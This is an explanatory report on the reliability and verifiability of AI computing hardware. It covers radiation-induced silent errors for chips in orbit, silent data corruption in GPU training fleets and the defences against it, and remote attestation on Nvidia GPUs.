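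The risk to an answer depends on how much chip time it takes. An answer that needs eight chips for ten seconds uses 80 chip-seconds and has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of coinciding with a silent error. A service that gave a million such answers a day would have about 22 affected. In practice, a chip handles many requests together, which lowers the risk for each one unless the error hits something they share, such as the model's weights.

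Training is harder, because thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and keep combining their results. Ten thousand chips would have about 88,000 silent errors a year, or one every six minutes. One wrong number could spread to every copy of the model. Most errors would probably do little harm, since training is already noisy, but nobody can assume that all of them would be harmless. Google says the effect on training needs further study.

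Uncorrectable memory errors would also interrupt the job about every 15 minutes. The hardware reports these errors, so the operator can resume from a saved copy of the work, but restarting thousands of chips that often would waste a lot of time. On Earth, technicians replace permanently failed TPUs by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the simplest alternative in orbit is to launch more TPUs than the job needs.

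These averages assume that the dose arrives evenly through the year and that errors on different chips are independent. A solar storm violates both assumptions because it raises the particle rate for the entire cluster at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one day brought a tenth of the year's dose. The ten thousand chips would then have about 8,800 silent errors that day, one every ten seconds, and an uncorrectable memory error every 25 seconds. A job that took a minute to restart would make almost no progress. The yearly total would be unchanged, so a provider that had promised the customer an annual average would not have broken its promise.

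If the storm was worse than the model predicted, the annual total would rise too. A satellite with a five-year life could have two quiet years followed by a bad one, so an operator's early record would not reliably predict the rest of the mission.

### How the test compares with qualification

A manufacturer qualifying a radiation-hardened part would typically test 22 chips from a lot. If all 22 pass, the manufacturer can be 90% confident that at least nine in ten chips in the lot are good, whereas testing a single chip that passes gives 90% confidence only that at least one in ten are good. Google's paper does not give the number of chips used in the other tests or the lots they came from.

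The one processor tested survived 20 times the dose a processor will receive in five years, so Trillium chips would have to vary enormously for many of them to fail. The memory has a much smaller margin. If memory from another lot began to malfunction at a third of the dose that affected the tested memory, it would not last the mission.

A bigger gap is that Google did not test with heavy ions, which imitate cosmic rays, though the paper lists cosmic rays as part of the radiation behind the shielding. A heavy ion can deposit much more charge along its track than a proton, so Trillium could still be prone to latch-up. Google has no figure to compare with the HPSC's latch-up result.

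The proton data can give a rough limit on destructive events. The chip that absorbed 15 krad kept working, so by the rule of three from the previous section, the 95% upper bound is three destructive events per 15 krad, or 0.03 per chip per year in orbit. That rate would be acceptable for one chip, but for an operator with ten thousand, losing up to 300 a year would be consistent with the test result. The true number may well be close to zero, but Google would need to expose more chips to show that, and the bound would still cover only protons.

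Google's conversion from beam to orbit is also simpler than the standard method, which sums over particle energies. Google multiplied the errors per rad measured in one beam by the yearly dose, which assumes that a rad causes as many errors in orbit as in the laboratory. Faster protons each deposit less energy, so a rad of 200 MeV protons contains about twice as many protons as a rad of 67 MeV protons. If protons at both energies were equally likely to cause an error, the error rate per rad would be twice as high at 200 MeV. The protons in the test had also slowed by an unknown amount before they reached the silicon, but the conversion of 7.9 million protons per rad fits the full 67 MeV. The estimate of nine silent errors a year could easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if the dose is right.

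Google also lacked a reliable count of the single flipped bits that error-correcting codes had repaired. This count is one of the most useful measures of memory health, because a rise can warn of trouble. The firmware in Trillium's memory reports these corrections only above a threshold that the memory's vendor sets and Google cannot change. Google could still count the errors that the code failed to repair.

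This affects how far the 44-rad figure applies to orbit. An uncorrectable error can occur when one particle flips several bits in the same word of memory, or when two particles flip one bit each before the first is repaired. The second kind becomes much more common when particles arrive quickly, and even the beam's lowest intensity was about 7,000 times the average dose rate in orbit. Two separate hits on the same word were probably still rare because the memory contains so many words, but the missing counts would have helped to check this. If such hits were not rare, the test overstated the error rate in orbit.

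Google's test was more informative than a traditional one in that it measured wrong results directly. It exposed a complete, powered server to radiation while the server ran the kind of program that customers would use. An engineer who only counts flipped bits in an idle chip has to guess how many of them will change a result.

The results may not carry over to the next TPU, so any newer chip needs its own test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips had become less sensitive to single particles as their transistors shrank, but that this trend stops beyond the 5-nanometre manufacturing generation.

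### Tests of other commercial chips

Public radiation data for Nvidia and AMD graphics processors mostly covers smaller devices. In April 2017, NASA tested an Nvidia GTX 1050, a cheap graphics card for home computers, with 200 MeV protons. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes the test as a baseline assessment because nobody had tested that part before.

Later tests used heavy ions as well as protons. Cannon, Lee and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US tested an Nvidia Xavier NX and an AMD Ryzen V1605B with both, looking for latch-up as well as flipped bits (*Proton and Heavy Ion SEE Data on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs*). Researchers in Barcelona, working with the European Space Agency, tested the Xavier NX and its successor, the Orin NX, at GANIL, a heavy-ion accelerator in France. *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*,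 by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that the Orin corrected about 80% of the events by itself. The researchers saw no destructive latch-up that a reboot could not clear at the energies tested.

The title of Futurum's article goes further than this evidence. The Xavier and Orin modules are small computers for robots, cameras and similar devices. They lack the stacked high-bandwidth memory of data-centre GPUs, and that type of memory was the part of Trillium most sensitive to dose. The 80% correction rate is also hard to interpret without the total number of events, because the remaining 20% could be one error a year or one a day.

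### What has flown and what is planned

The chip Starcloud launched in late 2025 was an H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia's technical notes on space computing (2026) list Hopper among the products that have already done AI work in orbit. This shows that such a chip can survive launch and run programs in space.

One chip gives much weaker evidence about rare errors. If the H100 had the same sensitivity as Trillium and received the same dose, it would make about nine silent errors in its first year. Starcloud would find them only if it compared the chip's results with known answers. Even if it checked every result for a year and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be three a year, or 30,000 a year for a cluster of ten thousand chips.

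Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit, to test the TPUs and the laser links. If each satellite carries four chips, the beam results predict about 70 silent errors a year across all eight, enough to check the prediction to within about 25%. The flight would also expose the chips to cosmic rays and to the real mixture of proton energies, which the beam did not. It would be much less useful for measuring permanent failures. If all eight chips survived a year, that would only show that the failure rate was below about 37% a year, a looser limit than the 3% from the beam.

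Nvidia and SpaceX have much larger plans. On 1 December 2026 they announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for satellites in low Earth orbit with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and 36 of its Vera processors. It is a compact version of a rack that Nvidia sells to data centres, with a target of a third of that rack's mass and volume. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that SpaceX will install it in its Starmind satellites. *Nvidia launches major space computing plan as Huang testifies to Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has given SpaceX permission for up to a million data-centre satellites. The first launch should come in the last quarter of 2027, with expansion in 2028, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026).

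Nvidia (2026) calls the design "space-qualified" in its announcement. A buyer of a radiation-hardened processor would expect that term to come with a dose rating, a latch-up threshold and an error rate for a stated orbit. Nvidia repeats the term on its product page without giving any of these. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that the technical notes describe how the system tolerates radiation and recovers when a particle disrupts it, but give no sustained performance result from an operating satellite. The headline figure of 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, is a projected peak at very low precision.

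Nvidia may have test data that it shares only with customers, but it could not give a complete error rate for the satellite. Its partners supply the spacecraft, cooling, solar panels and launch, so they decide the chips' shielding and orbit. The same computer could make several times as many errors in a lightly built satellite as in a heavy one.

Trillium's results show why a customer would want the figures. If Rubin GPUs had Trillium's silent error rate in the same orbit, a satellite with 72 of them would make nearly two silent errors a day. Rubin is a different chip made by a different process, so its rate could be much higher or lower.

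### What a customer on the ground can observe

A customer of an orbital data centre receives answers and can see how long they took, but spot-checking those answers is a poor way to measure a fault rate as low as Trillium's. If one inference in 3 million has a silent error, the customer would have to check about 9 million inferences for a 95% chance of seeing one. That would take a chip 104 days at one inference a second. Running the same work twice and comparing the results catches errors as they happen, but the customer then pays for both runs.

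Li and colleagues propose that satellites send data on energy, temperature, battery charge and radiation risk to the software that schedules AI work. If the operator shared this telemetry with customers, they could postpone a long job during a solar storm or repeat the work done in the worst hours. This would help with faults, but a dishonest operator could invent the telemetry. Solar storms are public events, so a provider that reported a steady particle rate throughout a large one would be hard to believe.

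Outsiders can also estimate how much electricity a satellite has. A building may have a hidden power cable, but a solar-powered satellite has only its panels and batteries, and telescopes can observe the panels. SpaceX has not published exact specifications for its Starlink v2 mini satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used other people's measurements of the satellites' brightness, among other evidence, to put the panel area at about 105 square metres. Sunlight carries 1.361 kilowatts per square metre in orbit. Allowing for gaps between the cells and an efficiency of 22%, they got

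105 × 0.9 × 0.22 × 1.361 ≈ 28 kilowatts

Van Berkel assumes more efficient panels and gets 40 kilowatts for the same satellite. A current rack of Nvidia GPUs uses about 120 kilowatts, so by either estimate this satellite could keep at most a third of a rack running. An operator who claimed to run a full rack on it all day would be wrong or lying, and some of the work would have to happen elsewhere.

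The satellite must also get rid of its heat, which in a vacuum it can do only by radiating it. The power a radiator gives off is

P = A × σ × T⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin and σ a physical constant, unrelated to the cross-section above. By van Berkel's calculation, 40 kilowatts at 370 K (97°C) needs about 38 square metres of surface. Photographs suggest that the real radiators are two to three times smaller, so the satellite may use less power than its panels could supply. He expects the infrared light from such satellites to be a nuisance for astronomers. A verifier could perhaps make use of it, because an instrument that measured the heat could tell whether a satellite was busy or idle.

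A verifier can use these estimates, without the operator's help, to work out the most computing a satellite can do. They are most useful when the verifier fears a large amount of undeclared work. They don't help the customer of the 70-billion-weight model from the first section, because a satellite running the 8-bit copy also gets hot, and the operator can fill the time saved with other customers' work.

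### Orbit as protection against tampering

Some proposals, such as SpaceTEE, treat orbit as protection against tampering. The name refers to a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. On the ground, an operator can open the server, attach probes to its wiring or try to read a secret key out of the chip. These attacks are extremely difficult, even for the operator, once the chip is 600 kilometres up and moving at more than 7 kilometres a second.

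This is an advantage over a server on the ground, where the customer has to trust locks and guards that the operator controls. But it begins only at launch. Before then, the manufacturer, the satellite builder and the launch company all handle the chip, and any of them could copy a key, replace a part or add a device that records data. For Kyber Galaxy, Nvidia supplies the computer and partners do the rest, so the customer would have to trust several companies.

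The operator also keeps a radio link to the satellite, which it needs for repairs. Li and colleagues describe SateLight, a system that updates applications on a satellite after launch and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. On the BUPT-2 satellite, it cut the time to transmit an update by more than half on average, and every update arrived correctly. A dishonest operator could use such a system to install the 8-bit model. Blocking all updates would prevent this but leave security flaws in place for the rest of the mission. As a compromise, the chip could accept only updates that an independent party has signed.

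Distance also keeps the verifier out. On the ground, an inspector can return a year later to check a seal or remove a chip for examination. Chips in orbit can be inspected only before launch, and radiation then causes faults that an operator could blame for a suspicious result. At one silent error per chip every 41 days, a single wrong answer would not show whether the operator was honest, though a pattern of wrong answers might.

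The secret key is the most vulnerable part of the scheme. If the chip receives its key in the factory and somebody keeps a copy, a server on the ground can sign messages that the customer cannot tell from the satellite's. The chip could instead create its key after launch, when nobody can reach it. The verifier would then need to know that the key belonged to the satellite, perhaps by receiving it with a radio dish pointed at the satellite's known position. The operator could still have the satellite relay a key from a server on the ground, unless an inspector had checked the hardware and software before launch and stayed with them until the rocket left.

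## Silent errors in data centres, and redundancy against them

Silent data corruption also happens on the ground, where radiation is a minor cause. Data-centre operators have traced most of it to chips with a small defect in the silicon. These chips passed the factory's tests and get most calculations right.

### The first reports

Meta, then called Facebook, began investigating such errors in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that was losing files while decompressing them. Engineers traced the losses to a single processor core. When the program used this core to calculate the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, the core returned 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. The program used the result as the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it.

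Particle strikes are random, so rerunning the program after one nearly always gives the right answer. This core kept making the same mistake, which pointed to a defect. By then Meta had found hundreds of CPUs with silent errors. *Cores that don't count*, a paper by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported a few defective cores in every several thousand machines that same year.

A factory has little time to test each chip and can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that defective chips reach data centres at least ten times as often as the industry's published targets allow. Meta (2025) also blames silicon defects for many silent errors. According to a summary of Meta's post in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, about one device in a thousand has a silent fault, while cosmic rays affect about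 one in a million.

### How often it happens in AI training

Meta published the best-known record in 2024, when it described training Llama 3's largest model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. Most of these failures were obvious, but Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Google estimated that silent data corruption affected Gemini training every week or two.

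Meta's six cases are only those that stopped the job and that somebody then diagnosed. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, later ran a detector called AEGIS to find errors that such a count misses (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). Over 35 million GPU-hours of training, in jobs of around 10,000 GPUs, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, so Meta's six could be a large undercount.

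At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. At the rate implied by Google's proton test, 10,000 Trillium chips in orbit would have a silent error about every six minutes. The figures are not quite comparable, because one incident on a defective GPU can involve many wrong numbers, but the gap is still very large.

ByteDance could also reduce its errors, because they came from a few bad GPUs. As it removed those GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to 5 in the second. A satellite operator can't reduce radiation errors this way, because radiation strikes good and bad chips alike.

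### What the errors do to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, so any difference had to come from the faulty one. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test.

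Even on the worst machine, errors changed the gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights) by at most 5.1% of their overall size. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data, looked the same on all the machines. But the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones, so training produced different models.

Silent errors can change a trained model without making it less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one machine the loss jumped suddenly near the end of a task, and the resulting model scored zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. Two other machines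 had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study on real faulty hardware, likewise found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

These fleet counts all come from training. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) studied inference by deliberately introducing errors into three language models on 13 tasks. The models were most vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token. An error in reading the prompt stays in the stored context that the model uses for every later token, and a wrong first token can change the rest of the answer.

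Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which adds little computation when the answer is long. However, both attempts use the same stored context, so if that context already contains an error, the two tokens can agree and both be wrong.

### Screening

The first defence is to find bad chips before they do any work. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study stress-tests each new machine's arithmetic units and the links between its chips. It then runs a short training job and compares the output with values calculated in advance. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a machine.

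Meta (2022) describes two ways to keep testing a fleet. Engineers can test a machine while it is out of service for other reasons, such as maintenance, but the tests must fit into that downtime. They can also run very short tests alongside the machine's normal work, which the tests must not slow down. Meta recommends using both methods.

A training job that lasts for months leaves few gaps for testing. Ma and colleagues confirmed that some of their faulty machines had been healthy when they entered service. Defects that develop with age seem to be common. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked confirmed cases at ByteDance and found that burn-in before deployment had caught only 25%, while another 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The study examined 23 defective GPUs, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the burn-in used for space parts would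 miss most of these defects.

Many defects also appear only in particular calculations. One of ByteDance's GPUs multiplied matrices correctly for some ranges of numbers and wrongly for others. When engineers repeated the exact work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. By the rule of three, a test would need about 300 million attempts to have a 95% chance of catching such a rare fault, which would take more than nine years at one attempt per second.

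The GPU makers' diagnostic tools found two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tested, and 30% of the faulty GPUs in the other ByteDance study. These figures somewhat understate what the tools can detect, because ByteDance had screened its GPUs before deployment and removed the easy cases. Still, a clean diagnostic report is weak evidence that a screened GPU has no defects.

### Running the work twice

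An operator who cannot trust a test can duplicate the real work and compare the results. This is useful only if two healthy machines produce exactly the same bits, and they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

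ByteDance fixes the order of every sum and the random numbers used in training. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.01%. When a job behaves strangely, their system, SDCHunter, divides the machines into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of machines. If the hashes disagree and it is unclear which half is right, a third set of machines breaks the tie. The job can restart without the suspect group within an hour, and engineers find the exact GPU later. SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time the paper was submitted.

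Without such a tool, engineers can lose weeks looking for a software bug. In one case, engineers at ByteDance ran the same job ten times from the same starting point. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped again at different steps in several later runs. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time.

Duplicating a job doubles the computation, so engineers look for work that the job already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses the second calculation to check the first. AEGIS does this too, and 12 of its 18 detections came from such comparisons. AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86%.

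The drawback of this saving is that both calculations run on the same GPU. If a defect always turns a given input into the same wrong output, as in Meta's 2021 example, the two results match and the error goes undetected. AEGIS succeeded partly because ByteDance's faulty GPUs did not always repeat their errors. When Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU, almost every result was right.

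Checking a calculation too often can also hide the fault. On one of Ma and colleagues' machines, errors were very rare when the researchers compared every part of the calculation, but present at every step when they compared less often. The frequent comparisons reduced the load on the chip, and this defect needed a heavy load to produce errors. Zheng and colleagues saw error rates fall on two GPUs for a similar reason.

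### Alarms and checkpoints

Operators can also watch the training itself for signs of trouble. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* lists the usual signs as a sudden change in the loss, or a value that has become infinite or "not a number" (NaN), which a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. If one appears, the operator goes back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other training data, and repeats the work to see whether the problem returns.

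These alarms add almost no overhead, but they miss most errors. In ByteDance's tests, monitoring the loss detected 16% of deliberately introduced faults, on average 127 steps after they occurred. A checkpoint saved in between may already contain the damage, so the operator needs to keep older ones. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a detector meant to react sooner. It looks for potentially harmful changes to the weights, and when it finds one, the software immediately repeats the latest step.

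### Checking a multiplication with sums

For matrix multiplication, an operator can use a cheaper check that also finds which number is wrong. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published it in 1984. Suppose a chip has to multiply these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

The semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is

C = [19 22; 43 50]

Now suppose a fault flips one bit, so that the chip returns 47 instead of 43. To check the rows, the software first adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15. It then multiplies A by these two sums:

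1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

These should equal the sums of the rows of C. The first row is correct, because 19 + 22 = 41. The second row adds up to 47 + 50 = 97, which is 4 more than the expected 93.

To check the columns, the software adds up each column of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by B:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The first column of C adds up to 19 + 47 = 66, again 4 too many, and the second column adds up to 72, which is correct. The error must be in the 47, where the second row meets the first column. Subtracting 4 from it gives the correct value, 43.

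Like the randomised check in the first section, checking the row and column sums takes far fewer steps than repeating a large multiplication. Two errors that cancel within a row would still show up in the column sums, but four errors arranged in a rectangle could cancel in both. Such a pattern rarely arises by accident, though someone cheating could easily create one.

Rounding makes the method harder to use in AI, where chips commonly store numbers in 16 bits. Ma and colleagues found that these sums could not reliably distinguish faults from rounding errors. Lei and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding up the numbers inside the chip, while they were still in 32 bits. Their check detected nearly all injected errors of a size that the 16-bit check missed every time. The 16-bit check did as well only on errors roughly 10,000 times as large.

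### Breaking things on purpose

Real silent errors are too rare and varied to show how well a defence works, so engineers also create their own. In fault injection, they flip chosen bits during a calculation and measure how many of the resulting errors the defence catches and how much damage the others do.

When researchers introduce faults deliberately to study their effects, the results depend on how realistic the faults are. The simplest method is to change numbers in the software. Other methods simulate the circuit, which is slow. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million hours of simulator time on a model of a data-centre GPU. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *LLM-PRISM*. They simulated defects in the H100's circuits, recorded more than 6,000 resulting error patterns, and reproduced these in software during 7,664 training runs.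 Infrequent faults usually did not ruin training, but faults in some circuits and number formats did so even at moderate rates.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on small versions of Llama and Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They caused 813 faults, about one per training step. Each fault flipped four bits in either 10 or 100,000 numbers. The table gives the results for the Llama model, which has about a billion weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

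| Defence | Extra training time | Rise in perplexity, 10 numbers per fault | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.04 | Training failed |
| Alarm for NaN or infinite values | Almost none | 4.04 | 28.6 |
| Alarm for jumps in loss | Almost none | 4.03 | 27.6 |
| Alarm for harmful updates | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | None | 0.17 |

The simple alarms kept the training from failing under the large faults but had no effect on the small ones. TrainSDC did much better, though not mainly by catching errors. One part checks for numbers that grow or shrink abnormally. In a separate test on Llama, this part caught 41 of 48 large faults but only 17 of 48 small ones. On Qwen, it caught 32 large faults and 7 small ones. There was one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

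TrainSDC protects against small faults mostly by making them harmless. A number's exponent sets its size, and in the format used here it has eight bits. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 can make the number thousands of times larger, or more, while changing a 1 to a 0 makes it smaller. Gradients tend to be tiny, and one of 2⁻¹⁵, for example, has the exponent bits 01110000. TrainSDC temporarily multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵, which turns these bits into 01111111. A flip in any of the last seven bits then shrinks the number, which does little damage. This step alone cut the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07.

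This is good for an operator, who mainly wants a working model, but less useful to a verifier who wants to know whether the hardware was reliable, because most small faults leave no record.

The study's models were at a very early stage of training, and the loss figures imply a normal perplexity of around 230, so a rise of 4 is less than 2%. A more serious limit is that Xia and colleagues assume that a fault does not repeat, but every defect that AEGIS found at ByteDance was permanent. TrainSDC calculates one sensitive part of the model twice on the same GPU and compares the results, so it would miss a defect that gave the same wrong answer both times.

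### Three machines and a vote

Two machines that disagree show that something is wrong, but not which of them is right. With three machines, the majority can decide. Suppose each gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of them fail:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is 0.001, the result is about 0.000003, so tripling the hardware makes errors over 300 times rarer. The real figure should be even lower, because two random faults rarely produce the same wrong answer. If all three answers differ, the system can report a failure instead of choosing one.

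The formula is accurate only if the machines fail independently. Suppose that one fault in a hundred has a common cause and affects all three machines in the same way. These faults alone produce a wrong majority with probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, more than three times the figure from the formula. If one fault in ten is shared, the probability is 0.0001. Adding a fourth or fifth identical machine would not help, because it would make the same mistake.

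Copies of a program share its bugs, a risk the designers of the Space Shuttle took seriously. The Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers, four of which ran the same flight software during launch and landing. Each of the four sent its own commands to the hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces, so if one failed, the other three could overpower its commands. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a bug in the shared software.

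The fifth computer therefore ran a simpler backup program that another company, Rockwell, had written separately. The crew could switch to it by hand but never had to in 135 missions. The fifth computer had the same hardware design as the others, so a flaw in that design could have disabled all five.

The first Shuttle launch showed both a benefit and a drawback of the second program. NASA postponed the launch from 10 to 12 April 1981 because the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. John Garman, a NASA software manager, later explained that a timing error in the main software had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing when the computers were switched on. The four main computers matched one another, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The mismatch with the backup did reveal it, but the link between the two programs was also another thing that could fail.

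Separate teams don't make fully independent mistakes either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 independently written versions of a program, all based on the same specification. Across a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Dissimilar software therefore reduces the share of common faults, but a safety case can't simply use 3p², because that formula assumes independent failures.

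### When one operator owns every copy

A dishonest operator is the extreme case of a common cause of failure. Suppose the customer of the 70-billion-weight model pays the provider to run every request on three machines and return the majority answer. The provider can run the cheaper 8-bit copy on all three, or run that copy once and report its answer three times. In both cases the three answers will agree, so the vote will not reveal the substitution.

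AEGIS and TrainSDC, the defences with lower overhead, have the same weakness. They add little computation because they are part of the training software, but the operator controls that software. An outsider who receives a report from them showing no errors has to trust that the operator ran them and left nothing out.

The customer can do better by sending the same request to three companies that do not share owners. If each cheats independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least two cheat is 2.8%. Two that both use the 8-bit copy could well outvote the honest one, because their answers would tend to match. Independence is also doubtful, because all three companies save money in the same way and may do so at the same busy times. They may also rent their GPUs from the same cloud provider, where a fault or a dishonest act could affect all three.

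Using different types of chip removes another shared cause of errors. A design flaw in an Nvidia GPU is unlikely to exist in a Google TPU, and the two use different low-level software. But different chips also round differently, so the customer has to accept small discrepancies instead of requiring identical bits. Changing the number of GPUs can also cause discrepancies. When Zheng and colleagues moved a job from 128 GPUs to 64, the loss changed by more than it did when they included a faulty GPU. A tolerance wide enough to allow for these differences may therefore miss a real fault, or the substitution of a model that takes slightly less compute.

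A customer who uses three providers also pays three times and shares its data with all of them. For an open model such as Llama, the customer can decide whether that is worth it. A developer with secret weights is unlikely to give them to two competitors to make voting possible, so its customers would need evidence from the one set of machines that runs the model.

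## Attestation on Nvidia GPUs, and what a signed report proves

Attestation is a way to get evidence of a chip's identity and software from a single provider. The chip signs a report of both with a key that the provider should not be able to access, even though it owns the chip. The provider should therefore be unable to forge a report.

The report would prove little if the operator could change the program just after the chip signed it. The program therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which stops the operator's software from reading or altering it. On most Nvidia systems, the TEE covers two chips. An Intel or AMD CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and encrypts its memory. An Nvidia GPU does the virtual machine's heavy calculations. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's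 protection cannot work without the CPU's, so a customer has to check both chips.

### One attestation from start to finish

In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published RATS, a general architecture for remote attestation. The machine supplies evidence, a verifier compares it with expected values, and a "relying party" decides what to do with the result. A customer can be both verifier and relying party, or leave the comparison to a service. The AI company Cohere hosts models under this architecture, and its *Remote Attestation* describes the process from the customer's side. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part of the process on an H100.

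Suppose that the provider of the 70-billion-weight model offers attestation. When the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The CPU combines the hashes in a protected register:

M_new = H(M_old ∥ H(software))

H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two values end to end. M depends on everything the server has loaded and the order in which it loaded it, so an operator who loads an extra program cannot restore the earlier value.

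The GPU starts from code fixed in its silicon and accepts only firmware (its built-in low-level software) that Nvidia has signed. It then creates a signing key from a factory-set secret and the hashes of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key.

The customer's software now sends the server a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before. The CPU and the GPU each put the nonce in a report and sign the report. Without a nonce, the provider could save a good report on Monday, change the software, and send the saved report on Tuesday. The CPU's report also contains a public encryption key that the virtual machine created. The matching private key never leaves the virtual machine.

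The customer's software checks the GPU's signature by following a chain of five certificates, each a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular owner. The chain begins with Nvidia's root certificate, continues through certificates for the chip's model, the factory system that registered the chip and the individual chip, and ends with one for the key that signed the report. The customer has to use its own copy of the root certificate, because a dishonest provider could supply a false root and a matching chain. The software also checks with Nvidia whether any of the certificates have been revoked, which Nvidia should do if it learns that somebody has stolen a key.

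The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. If the signature is valid, the software compares these records with signed lists of expected values, which Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists other conditions, such as that the GPU's debugging tools are off, since they could expose the customer's data. The CPU's report goes through a similar check, with certificates from Intel or AMD and expected values for the virtual machine's software.

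If everything matches, the customer encrypts the prompt with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine can decrypt the prompt, so the provider cannot show a report from one server and run the request on another. A developer can similarly protect secret weights by encrypting them and releasing the key only to a machine that passes the check.

Cohere's Intel servers instead use what the IETF calls the passport model. Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the customer checks only the token. This is simpler, but the customer relies on Intel's judgement. Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, which Cohere's AMD servers also use. Nvidia makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the expected values and decides whether the report matches them. A customer can run Nvidia's checking software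 locally instead, but the software still compares the report with values from Nvidia.

### From one GPU to a rack

The 16-bit model needs two GPUs, so the connection between them also needs protection. On the H100, Nvidia's multi-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025), and the GPU's high-bandwidth memory is not encrypted either (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts both. It can protect up to eight GPUs as a group, but on one common server, the B300, the operator's software still manages the switches that connect them (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026).

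The newest generation on sale is Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Its main product is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and Nvidia says confidential computing now covers the whole rack. Nvidia makes the CPUs too, so a customer no longer gets reports from two competing manufacturers.

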